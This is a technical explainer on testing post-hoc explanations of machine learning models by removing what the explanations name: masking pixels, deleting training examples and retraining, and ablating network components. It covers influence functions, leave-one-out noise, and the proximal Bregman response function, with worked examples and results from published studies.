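# Testing explanations that point to training examples or model components by removing them

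## What it means to test an explanation by removing what it names

Machine learning models such as image classifiers and language models compute their outputs from weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training on many examples. Reading the weights rarely reveals why a model gave a particular output, so researchers have built separate methods that explain outputs after training. The explanations these methods produce are called post-hoc explanations. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast them with the intrinsic explanation that a decision tree provides, since anyone can read off the branches that led to a decision. The most familiar post-hoc explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of an image by how much they supposedly mattered to a classifier's answer. Other methods name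 the training examples behind an output, or the internal parts of the network that computed it.

Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the model's output. It differs from how convincing people find the explanation, which Yang and colleagues call persuasibility and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation with no fidelity may be the worst kind to give that judge. Jacovi and Goldberg also want fidelity treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the computation it describes and will depart from it on some inputs.

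Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by looking at it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's computation would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They add that checking whether users make better decisions does not measure fidelity either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the words the model relied on. Real methods have also produced explanations that depend little on what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random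 numbers and found that the heatmaps drawn by a technique called guided backpropagation looked much the same. An odd-looking heatmap is no easier to judge, because it may come from a faulty explanation method or from a sound method applied to a flawed model, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*.

### Masking the pixels that a heatmap marks

For heatmaps the standard test is to mask the marked pixels, run the image through the model again and measure how far the prediction drops. If those pixels mattered, the drop should be large. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, write this as a formula. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

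Fid⁺ = average over test images of c(x) − c(x with the named pixels masked).

If masking takes a classifier from 90% correct to 30% correct, Fid⁺ is 0.6. A common refinement is to mask the image in steps, starting with the pixels the heatmap ranks highest, and plot the model's confidence after each step. The area under this deletion curve is small when confidence drops sharply in the early steps, so a smaller area suggests a better heatmap.

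The result depends heavily on how the pixels are masked. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans, removing 5% of the image at a time. When they painted patches black, the well-known Grad-CAM method scored an area of 0.347, against 0.355 for removing patches in random order, and the confidence intervals overlapped. They then used attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch at all. With the same model and heatmaps, Grad-CAM now scored 0.336 and random order 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches, whose intensity was outside the range found in the test scans, disturbed the model so much that it hardly mattered which ones they painted. Zheng and colleagues call this the out-of-distribution problem. A model's reaction to an input unlike its training data may reflect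 the strangeness of the input and reveal little about the missing pixels.

The MRI study covers one classifier with an accuracy of only 0.57, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to other classifiers. Sensitivity to masking is a wider concern, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still relies on deletion curves and insertion curves, which restore pixels to an empty image, but runs them with two ways of masking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of fidelity is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the proxies do not always agree.

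### Explanations that name training examples or components

Suppose a photo classifier labels a picture "dog", and someone explains that particular training images caused that label. Training data attribution methods produce such explanations by scoring each training example for its effect on a chosen model output. The query is the test input or output being explained.

A training image affects the model's output on a query through the weights. During training, the loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and each training step uses it to move the weights a little towards a lower loss. A dog photo therefore causes small shifts across the weights, which mix with the shifts from all the other photos. The weights also depend on the random seed, which fixes choices such as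 their starting values and the order of the examples, so another seed yields a somewhat different model from the same data. Influential images need not look like the query. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a formula that estimates the effect of deleting a training example, and found photos of dogs among the images that most helped a network to recognise a fish.

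The other kind of explanation names parts of the network, as in "these attention heads made it say Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced most of the model's ability to answer "Mary" to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

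GPT-2 small is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. An attention head moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit, such as a head or an MLP layer. Its activations are the values it computes for a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. The model finally converts the residual stream into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues measured the logit for the right name minus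 the logit for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences.

After describing the masking test on images and text, Yang and colleagues extend it to training samples and model components in a single sentence. They write that such operations "are properly applied as well" to explanations that consist of either. They cite Koh and Liang for training samples, and *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* by Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) for components. The latter paper describes ablation as removing a component and retraining, then proposes a causal model of a network's filters that avoids the retraining. The sentence by Yang and colleagues does not specify how to remove a training sample or a component, or what would count as passing.

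Later work on evaluation has mostly focused on input features. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. They list 75 references for tests that perturb the features an explanation ranks highly, and two for tests that retrain a model after changing the data around its influential examples. These figures count proposals, not uses, so they understate how often researchers run either test. Still, none of the review's five types of explanation is a set of heads or neurons.

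### The four parts of a removal test

A removal test removes the elements an explanation names, or all the others, and compares the change in output with what the explanation predicts. To run one, a researcher must choose which elements can be removed, how to remove them, which output to measure, and how to compare the observed change with the predicted one. If U is the full set of elements, S is the part to remove, and f is the output, then the observed change is f(U) − f(U without S). Many explanations give each element a score, and the predicted change is then the sum of the scores in S.

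*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a similar scheme to organise 26 methods for explaining predictions by input features. It shows that each method amounts to a choice of how to remove features, which model behaviour to look at, and how to summarise each feature's influence. A test of an explanation also requires the first two choices, but it replaces the summary with a comparison. The paper traces the idea of explaining by removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

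| Part of the test | Pixels | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can go | Pixels or patches of one input | Members of the training set | Neurons, filters, attention heads, layers |
| Removal operation | Overwrite with black or an average colour, or block the patch | Train again without the example, or estimate the result | Replace the activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input |
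| Measured output | Label or confidence on the masked image | Loss or class score on the query, from the new model | Loss or logit difference on the same input |
| Comparison rule | Drop against that for random pixels, or correlation with summed scores | Predicted against actual change after retraining | Predicted against actual change after replacement |

The comparison is often a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks, so only the order counts. If an explanation predicts changes of 1, 2 and 3 and the observed changes are 1, 2 and 30, Spearman correlation is 1 and Pearson correlation is about 0.88. For pixels, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) removes 100 random subsets, each about 5% of the input values, and computes the Pearson correlation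 between the summed scores and the drops in the prediction. Both measures ignore scale, so an explanation that predicts every change to be ten times too large can still score 1.

The common form reflects shared methods as well as shared notation. *MAGIC* (2025) describes training data attribution as predicting a model's output directly from the choice of training data, so the function f includes all of training. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) notes that components fit the same framework if f runs the network with the activations of all components outside a chosen subset held constant. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing that methods for features, training data and components differ mainly in perspective and share their techniques. One can grey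 out part of an image, leave out a training example or disturb an activation, and in each case gradients can approximate the full experiment, or a linear model can predict the effect of removing many elements at once. They use the parallel to look for techniques that one area has not yet adopted. For example, second-order derivatives were in use for features and training data but not yet for components.

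Zhang and colleagues also report an opposing view, that the three research areas have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Their own case for unifying the areas is strong for how scores are calculated but weaker for the removal operation. They note that perturbing with zeros, averages or random values should in theory give similar results but often gives notably different ones.

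Masking a pixel means overwriting its value in the input. The weights and the other pixels stay the same, and the test requires only one more run of the model. Except that the masked image is strange, this is close to what Mill asked for.

Training absorbs an example into the weights, and no particular weight holds it, so removing the example means training a different model without it. The test then compares two models instead of two runs of the same model. If the new training run also uses a new random seed, the two models differ in both their training data and their seed.

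A model component has a specific location in the network, but removing it means replacing its output with another value, even if that value is zero. Later parts of the network then use the replacement. Wang and colleagues warn that later components may depend on an attention head's average activation as a kind of constant, and they found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results. They instead used average activations over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. The measured effect of a head therefore always depends on the chosen replacement.

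### Removing what is named and keeping only what is named

Masking the marked pixels tests whether they are necessary for the output. One can also mask everything else, to test whether the marked pixels are sufficient for it. Zheng and colleagues define the matching score as

Fid⁻ = average over test images of c(x) − c(x with only the named pixels kept),

and here a good explanation scores near zero, because the model should manage with the named pixels alone.

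An explanation can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" whenever it detects a snout or a tail, and a photo shows both. A heatmap that marks only the snout passes the sufficiency test, because the classifier still answers "dog" when only the snout is left. It fails the necessity test, because the classifier still detects the tail and answers "dog" when the snout is removed. If the classifier required both features, the same heatmap would pass the necessity test and fail the sufficiency test.

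Researchers use different names for these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg, following earlier work on text, call the effect of removing the top-ranked features "comprehensiveness" and the effect of keeping only those features "sufficiency". Zhang and colleagues use "fidelity" for keeping the top-scored elements and "inverse fidelity" for removing them. Zheng and colleagues call both "fidelity" and distinguish them with a plus or minus sign.

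Sufficiency tests usually remove far more. Keeping the top 5% of an image means masking the other 95%, which takes the input much further from the training data. The problem is worse with training examples, because a network trained on only ten dog photos learns almost nothing. Krishnan and Wu, whose test Dembinsky and colleagues describe, avoided this by keeping the whole dataset and randomly flipping the labels of every example that the explanation did not name. The circuit of components that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of attention head and token position, so running it alone means replacing the activations of nearly all the others.

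## Deleting one training example and retraining

If an explanation credits one dog photo with a classifier's answer, the most direct test is to delete that photo, train the classifier again and look at the answer. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect. Most studies measure it on the query's loss:

leave-one-out effect = loss on the query after training without the example − loss on the query after training on all the data.

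A positive effect means that the loss rose when the model was retrained without the example, so the example had been helping. The effect equals f(U) − f(U without S) when f is the negative of the loss.

Measuring the effect of every example in a dataset of n examples takes n extra training runs. The influence function is the standard way to estimate these effects without retraining. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to see how much a single data point changes an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks.

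### Deriving the influence function

Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with weights θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

J(θ) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(zᵢ, θ) over all i.

An example is either in the dataset or out of it, but calculus needs a quantity that can change gradually. The derivation therefore turns down the weight of example z instead of deleting it. In the version that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, the new objective is

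J(θ) − (ε/n) ℓ(z, θ).

At ε = 0 the example counts fully, and at ε = 1 it is gone. Let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise this objective. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) − (ε/n) ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term gives H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of J, the table of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term gives −(1/n) ∇ℓ(z, θ*). Rearranging,

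dθ/dε = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This is the speed at which the optimum starts to move as z fades out. The first-order approximation assumes that the optimum keeps this speed all the way to ε = 1, so the same expression estimates the total shift in the weights. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that shift:

predicted effect = (1/n) ∇ℓ(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*),

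where q is the query.

An example gets a large score if its gradient is large, which happens when the model still fits it badly, and if that gradient points along directions that matter for the query. The factor H⁻¹ shrinks the score in directions where J curves steeply. Koh and Liang describe this curvature as the resistance of the other training examples. If moving the weights in some direction would raise the loss on many of those examples, deleting z will not move the weights far that way.

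The derivation needs a loss with second derivatives and a strictly convex objective with a single minimum. Convexity guarantees that H has an inverse and makes the optimum without z unique. Training must also reach the minimum, where the gradient is zero. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse, so Wang and colleagues follow common practice and replace it with G + λI, where G approximates the Hessian without negative curvature and λ is a small positive number called damping. In neural networks, the formula may track the proximal Bregman response function more closely than the leave-one-out effect.

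### An example with four numbers

In a small example, the model is the mean of its training data, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so it equals 4. The loss on a number is half its squared distance from the model, so the training objective is convex with Hessian H = 1, and the mean is its exact optimum. The loss on a query of 5 is 0.5.

Deleting the 1 raises the mean to 5 and lowers the query's loss to zero, a change of −0.5. The gradient of the loss on the 1 is 4 − 1 = 3, so the formula predicts that the mean will rise by 3/4. The query's gradient is 4 − 5 = −1, so the predicted change in its loss is 3/4 × (−1) = −0.75.

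| Deleted number | New mean | Actual change in the query's loss | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 4.667 | −0.444 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.333 | −0.278 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | +4.0 | +1.5 |

The formula ranks the four numbers in the correct order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, mostly because the 10's value is far from the others in both columns. But the formula's prediction is less than half the actual effect for the 10 and one and a half times the actual effect for the 1.

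Every assumption holds here, so the errors come only from treating deletion as a small change. Deleting z shifts the mean by (4 − z)/3, because three numbers remain, but the formula divides by four. The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is a parabola, so it omits half the square of the shift. Both errors make the prediction too small when the 10 is deleted, but they partly cancel when the 1 is deleted. Both become negligible when there are thousands of examples and deleting one barely changes the model.

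The perfect ranking depends on the query. When the query moves to 4.4, closer to the model's answer, the formula predicts changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.6, but the actual changes are +0.1, −0.044, −0.078 and +2.8. The prediction for removing the 1 has the wrong sign, and the Spearman correlation falls to 0.2. The model already does well on this query, so the gradient is small and the curvature that the formula neglects determines the result.

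### How the formula compared with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression, which has a convex objective, on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

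They then tried a small convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier with 2,616 weights. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and they had to add damping. To save time, they continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps without the deleted image instead of retraining from scratch. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.86 over the 100 training images with the largest predicted effects. For several years this was one of the few pieces of evidence that influence functions work on neural networks.

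Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) extended the comparison to larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, then took the 40 training images with the largest predicted effects on each. They also continued training from the trained weights, for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks lower in the table are generally larger and deeper.

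| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one query and 40 training images, so its standard error is roughly 0.16 and small differences mean little. The overall decline with size is still clear. Agreement is also usually better for the high-loss query, as expected from the four-number example, although Basu and colleagues say the precise reasons for the variation are hard to establish.

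Basu and colleagues also found that the correlation varied with weight decay and network width. On Iris, a dataset small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, the correlation was lower with weight decay (0.42) than without it (0.69). For the small CNN, agreement dropped sharply when they tested images at the 30th percentile of predicted influence instead of the top-ranked ones. A test of only the top-ranked examples, like Koh and Liang's, therefore overstates how well the formula works on the rest.

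The largest test used ResNet50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photos. All correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then gave the original model the same two extra passes over the data with nothing deleted. The loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Extra training alone could change a query's loss by more than they could expect from deleting one photo. The low correlations on ImageNet may reflect a bad formula, but the measurements used to test it were also unreliable.

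Later work supports the idea that the formula is not the only source of error. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, called the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the formula. Wang and colleagues found that much of the error can come from computing H⁻¹ times a gradient, which is difficult in a large network. A more accurate method raised the agreement with retraining from 0.25 to 0.6 on a convolutional network. They averaged over several models and deleted random halves of the data instead of single examples, so these figures are not comparable with those of Basu and colleagues.

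### Choices that "delete and retrain" leaves open

The definition of the leave-one-out effect treats training as a function that takes only a dataset and returns a model. In practice, training needs several other inputs, and deleting an example does not determine whether or how they should change.

Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the trained weights. Continuing takes little compute, but the trained weights already carry the deleted example's influence, and further training may not remove it. Basu and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar weights and similar correlations. Their ImageNet result shows that continuing also requires a control model that gets the same extra training on all the data.

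Experimenters also choose whether to reuse the original seed when retraining. Reusing it means that as little as possible differs between the two models apart from the deletion.

Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. Even with the same seed, deleting an example leaves a gap in one batch per epoch, or pass over the data. A researcher can leave that batch one example short, set the deleted example's loss to zero, or move every later example up one place, which changes all the later batches. Leaving the batch short and zeroing the loss can also give different results. In a batch of eight, the seven remaining examples each count for 1/7 of the step if the code averages over the examples present, and for 1/8 if it still divides by eight.

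Retraining can keep either the number of epochs fixed, which can mean fewer steps on the smaller dataset, or the number of steps, which makes the remaining examples come up slightly more often. For a single deletion, the difference is at most one step per epoch, but the effect of the deletion is also tiny.

Training order alone can change an example's influence score considerably. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on digits twice, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. Standard methods gave one of these images a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came later.

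### Why training noise can hide the effect of one example

Training noise is the difference between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. As a dataset grows to n examples, the effect of each example shrinks roughly as 1/n, but training noise does not shrink at the same rate. In a large dataset, removing one example can therefore change the model far less than changing the seed does.

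Suppose a query's loss varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the true effect of deleting an example is to change that loss by δ. If the runs with and without the example use unrelated seeds, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 σ. Averaging over N pairs of runs reduces this to σ√(2/N). For δ to be at least twice that size, N must be at least 8(σ/δ)². If σ is ten times δ, testing one example requires 800 pairs of runs.

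Sharing seeds helps more when the losses of paired runs are more strongly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the number of pairs needed falls to 8(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)², or 80 when ρ = 0.9.

Experiments confirm that a single measurement of a leave-one-out effect is unreliable. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, computed these effects several times. The average correlation was at most 0.043 between effects from different initialisations and at most 0.112 between effects from different data orders. If a researcher deleted each example once and ranked the examples by effect, repeating the process with another seed would produce an almost unrelated ranking.

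Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the effect of each training example on each query as a distribution instead of a single number. They kept the computation manageable by using only 150 training images of three digits from MNIST and 500 images from CIFAR-10. To delete an example, they set its weight in the loss to zero. They trained ten models on each version of the dataset, with and without the example, and kept the last five checkpoints of each model, which gave 50 samples for each version of the dataset. For each pair of training example and query, they ran a t-test to check whether the average effect differed from zero. The p-value from this test is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally look for values below 0.05.

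With a two-layer CNN and varying initial weights, the p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When the initial weights were fixed and only the batch order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the initial weights contributed more noise than the order. Larger models were noisier. On the digits, a vision transformer had an average p-value of 0.786 even with fixed initial weights.

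These averages are rough guides. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so 0.692 suggests that the test was too cautious. This may be because Nguyen and colleagues compute the variance over every combination of a run with the example and a run without it, rather than only over the pairs that share initial weights, which loses the benefit of pairing. Five checkpoints from one run are also not independent samples.

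In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found rare pairs of training example and query with effects well above the noise, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for those pairs. They also compared influence functions and three other scoring rules with the averaged leave-one-out effects. For models trained on the digits from varying initial weights, none of the average scores correlated with the average effects.

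### The expected leave-one-out effect

Because retraining is noisy, the effect of removing an example can be defined as an average over random seeds. This expected leave-one-out effect is the query's average loss after training without the example minus its average loss after training on the full dataset. A single run gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more runs makes it more accurate.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the mean influence. They argue that leave-one-out testing is "not broken, just noisy", and that a low correlation with a few retrained models does not show that a scoring method is wrong. A method should predict how the distribution of trained models changes, and no method can predict the random part of a single run.

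Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming convexity. One can differentiate through every training step to find how the final parameters depend on the weight given to one example, rather than asking where the optimum moves. They prove that, if a run settles into a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, this derivative approaches the influence function at that minimum, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The influence function then predicts how each run's final parameters would shift, whichever minimum the run ended in. On a small regression task, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

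The average effect of deleting an example can hide differences between runs. In another of their small regression tasks, deleting one point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Panda and colleagues give a simpler case with two harmful examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten, so the expected effects are equal. The first is the better one to delete for someone who will retrain once, and the second for someone who will train many models and keep the best. Instead of using the average change, Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from the results whether a model had trained with the example. They note that measuring this directly would take hundreds of retrainings.

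Averaging over seeds also changes what the test measures. The expected effect describes the dataset and the training procedure, whereas a user who asks why a particular model labelled a photo "dog" is asking about one training run. An example could matter in that run but have almost no effect on average. A high score on the averaged test is therefore good evidence for an attribution method, but weaker evidence for its explanation of any one model.

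### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 training runs

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that deals with most of these difficulties. LoRIF is an influence function method for language models that saves storage by compressing each training example's gradient. The paper compares it with LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients but stores more numbers per example.

They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 487 other passages as queries. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 training passages at random to delete. This avoids the bias of testing only the passages that a method ranks highest.

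For each of 50 seeds, Li and colleagues trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Each run lasted three epochs in batches of eight, or 384 steps. All the runs for a seed shared the same initial weights, data order and batches. Deleting a passage left its batch in each epoch with seven passages and didn't change the other batches, so only three of the 384 batches differed from those of the model trained on all the data. The researchers also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic computation.

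For each query and deleted passage, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. They also averaged each method's scores over the 50 models trained on all the data. Then, for each query, they computed the Spearman correlation between each method's 50 averaged scores and the 50 averaged changes in loss.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation over 487 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.3648 | 0.3529 to 0.3767 |
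| LoRIF | 0.3966 | 0.3847 to 0.4082 |

Both methods clearly give information about the effects of deleting single examples, even for passages chosen at random. This is evidence against generalizing the result from Nguyen and colleagues, who found no correlation between average scores and average effects on their small digit dataset. The two experiments differ in model, data and scoring method, so it is unclear why their results differ.

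The agreement is moderate, but the true figure may be higher because some training noise remains in the measured effects after averaging over 50 seeds. This noise limits the correlation that even a perfect method could reach. If it made up half of the variance in the averaged effects, the limit would be about 0.7. Correlating the averages from 25 seeds with those from the other 25 would give an estimate of this limit, but the published protocol does not include that check.

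The intervals understate the uncertainty because Li and colleagues resampled only the queries, keeping the same 50 deleted passages and the same 50 seeds. Another 50 passages could give a different average. LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA, about 0.03, is more reliable than either figure alone because both methods were tested on the same deletions, but it also depends on which passages were deleted. LoRIF also beat LoGRA on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests summed scores against models retrained on random subsets. These rank correlations don't measure whether either method predicts the size of an effect.

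The compute required depends on the number of deletions and seeds but hardly on the number of queries, because each retrained model can be tested on every query. The 2,550 runs produced 24,350 averaged effects, but for only 50 of the 1,024 passages. Testing all 1,024 the same way would take 51,250 runs. The full WikiText-103 training set has 232,585 passages, so testing them all would take more than 11 million runs, each about 227 times as long. It would probably also take more seeds, since each passage would be a much smaller share of the data.

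## Other definitions of removing a training example

Influence scores agree only moderately with leave-one-out effects in neural networks, even when researchers average both over many seeds. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that retraining is the wrong standard of comparison and that the influence formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, which they define. Later papers have proposed other quantities for attribution scores to predict.

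### Five steps from retraining to the influence estimate

Bae and colleagues start from full retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the number an influence function program produces. They call the differences caused by the first three steps "gaps", because those steps change what removal means, and the differences caused by the last two "errors", because those steps are approximations.

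The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). In a neural network, the two can end at different minima.

Suppose a model has two weights, both initially 0, and two training examples. The loss on the first example is zero when the first weight is 2, and the loss on the second is zero when the second weight is 3. Training on both examples ends at (2, 3). Retraining from scratch without the second example ends at (2, 0), because nothing moves the second weight. Retraining from (2, 3) on only the first example changes nothing, because the model already fits it. The influence function also predicts no change, since the gradient on a perfectly fitted example is zero.

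The proximity gap comes from the damping term λ. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to penalizing squared distance from the trained weights in the retraining objective. The damped formula therefore estimates the result of retraining that stays close to the original model. Stopping warm-start retraining early has a similar effect.

The non-convergence gap is the effect of extra training on a model that had not reached a minimum. The same effect made the ImageNet test by Basu and colleagues unreliable. Bae and colleagues regard it as a nuisance, and when it makes the influence function and the retrained model disagree, they consider the influence function more informative.

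Linearisation error comes from treating deletion as a small change, as in the four-number example. Solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient. Bae and colleagues approximated it with LiSSA, an algorithm that builds up the answer over thousands of iterations.

### The proximal Bregman objective

To define the quantity that remains after the first three steps, Bae and colleagues replace the training objective with another one. Write θˢ for the weights at which training stopped, and f(θ, xᵢ) for the model's output on training input xᵢ. To remove example z, they find the weights θ that minimise

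(1/n) × the sum of Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) over all i − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It measures them with the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. This is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from yˢ. If the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is ½(y − yˢ)² and the true label drops out. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the first term amounts to training on the old model's predictions in place of the labels.

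The second term raises the loss on z, counteracting the example's contribution to training. The third, the damping penalty, keeps the weights close to θˢ. Without the second term, θˢ would minimise the objective exactly, whether or not the original training had converged, so any movement away from θˢ is a response to removing z. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the resulting weights as a function of how strongly z is down-weighted.

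To illustrate the difference, suppose the model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped training early, at 3 instead of 4, and the damping is zero. The table gives the model's movement away from 3 after each deletion.

| Deleted number | Warm-start retraining to the new mean | PBRF | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |
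| 10 | −1.00 | −2.33 | −1.75 |

A model at 3 already fits the training example 3 perfectly, so removing that example does not change the PBRF. Retraining without it moves the model to 4.33, mostly because the original run had stopped short of 4. The influence function differs from the PBRF only by linearisation error, which makes every estimated change a quarter too small.

All three columns rank the deletions in the same order, so a correlation between them would hide the difference. In a network, however, extra training changes many weights at once, and its effect on a query's loss can vary from one deletion to the next.

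### An experiment with 20 deletions per model

Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, then picked 20 training examples at random and removed them one at a time. For cold-start retraining they reused the original initial weights and batch order. For warm-start retraining and the PBRF they started from the trained weights and ran for half the original number of epochs. They then compared the changes in test loss with the influence estimates. The table shows the Spearman correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

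| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so most of the differences between the two kinds of retraining could be chance. For most of the networks, the PBRF's advantage is much too large to be chance. Its exact size is less certain, since an appendix to the paper gives 0.91 instead of 0.99 for the MLP.

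They also measured how far each of the five steps moved the network's outputs on the training data. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the three gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while the linearisation and solver errors were 0.001 and 0.002. For a small transformer trained on news text, the gaps were 58, 31 and 62, and the errors were 5.0 and 3.3. For logistic regression, where the formula's assumptions hold, all five were zero to three decimal places. These are absolute distances, and removing one example may itself move the outputs very little, so the correlations are better evidence that the formula is accurate than small errors alone, which do not prove it.

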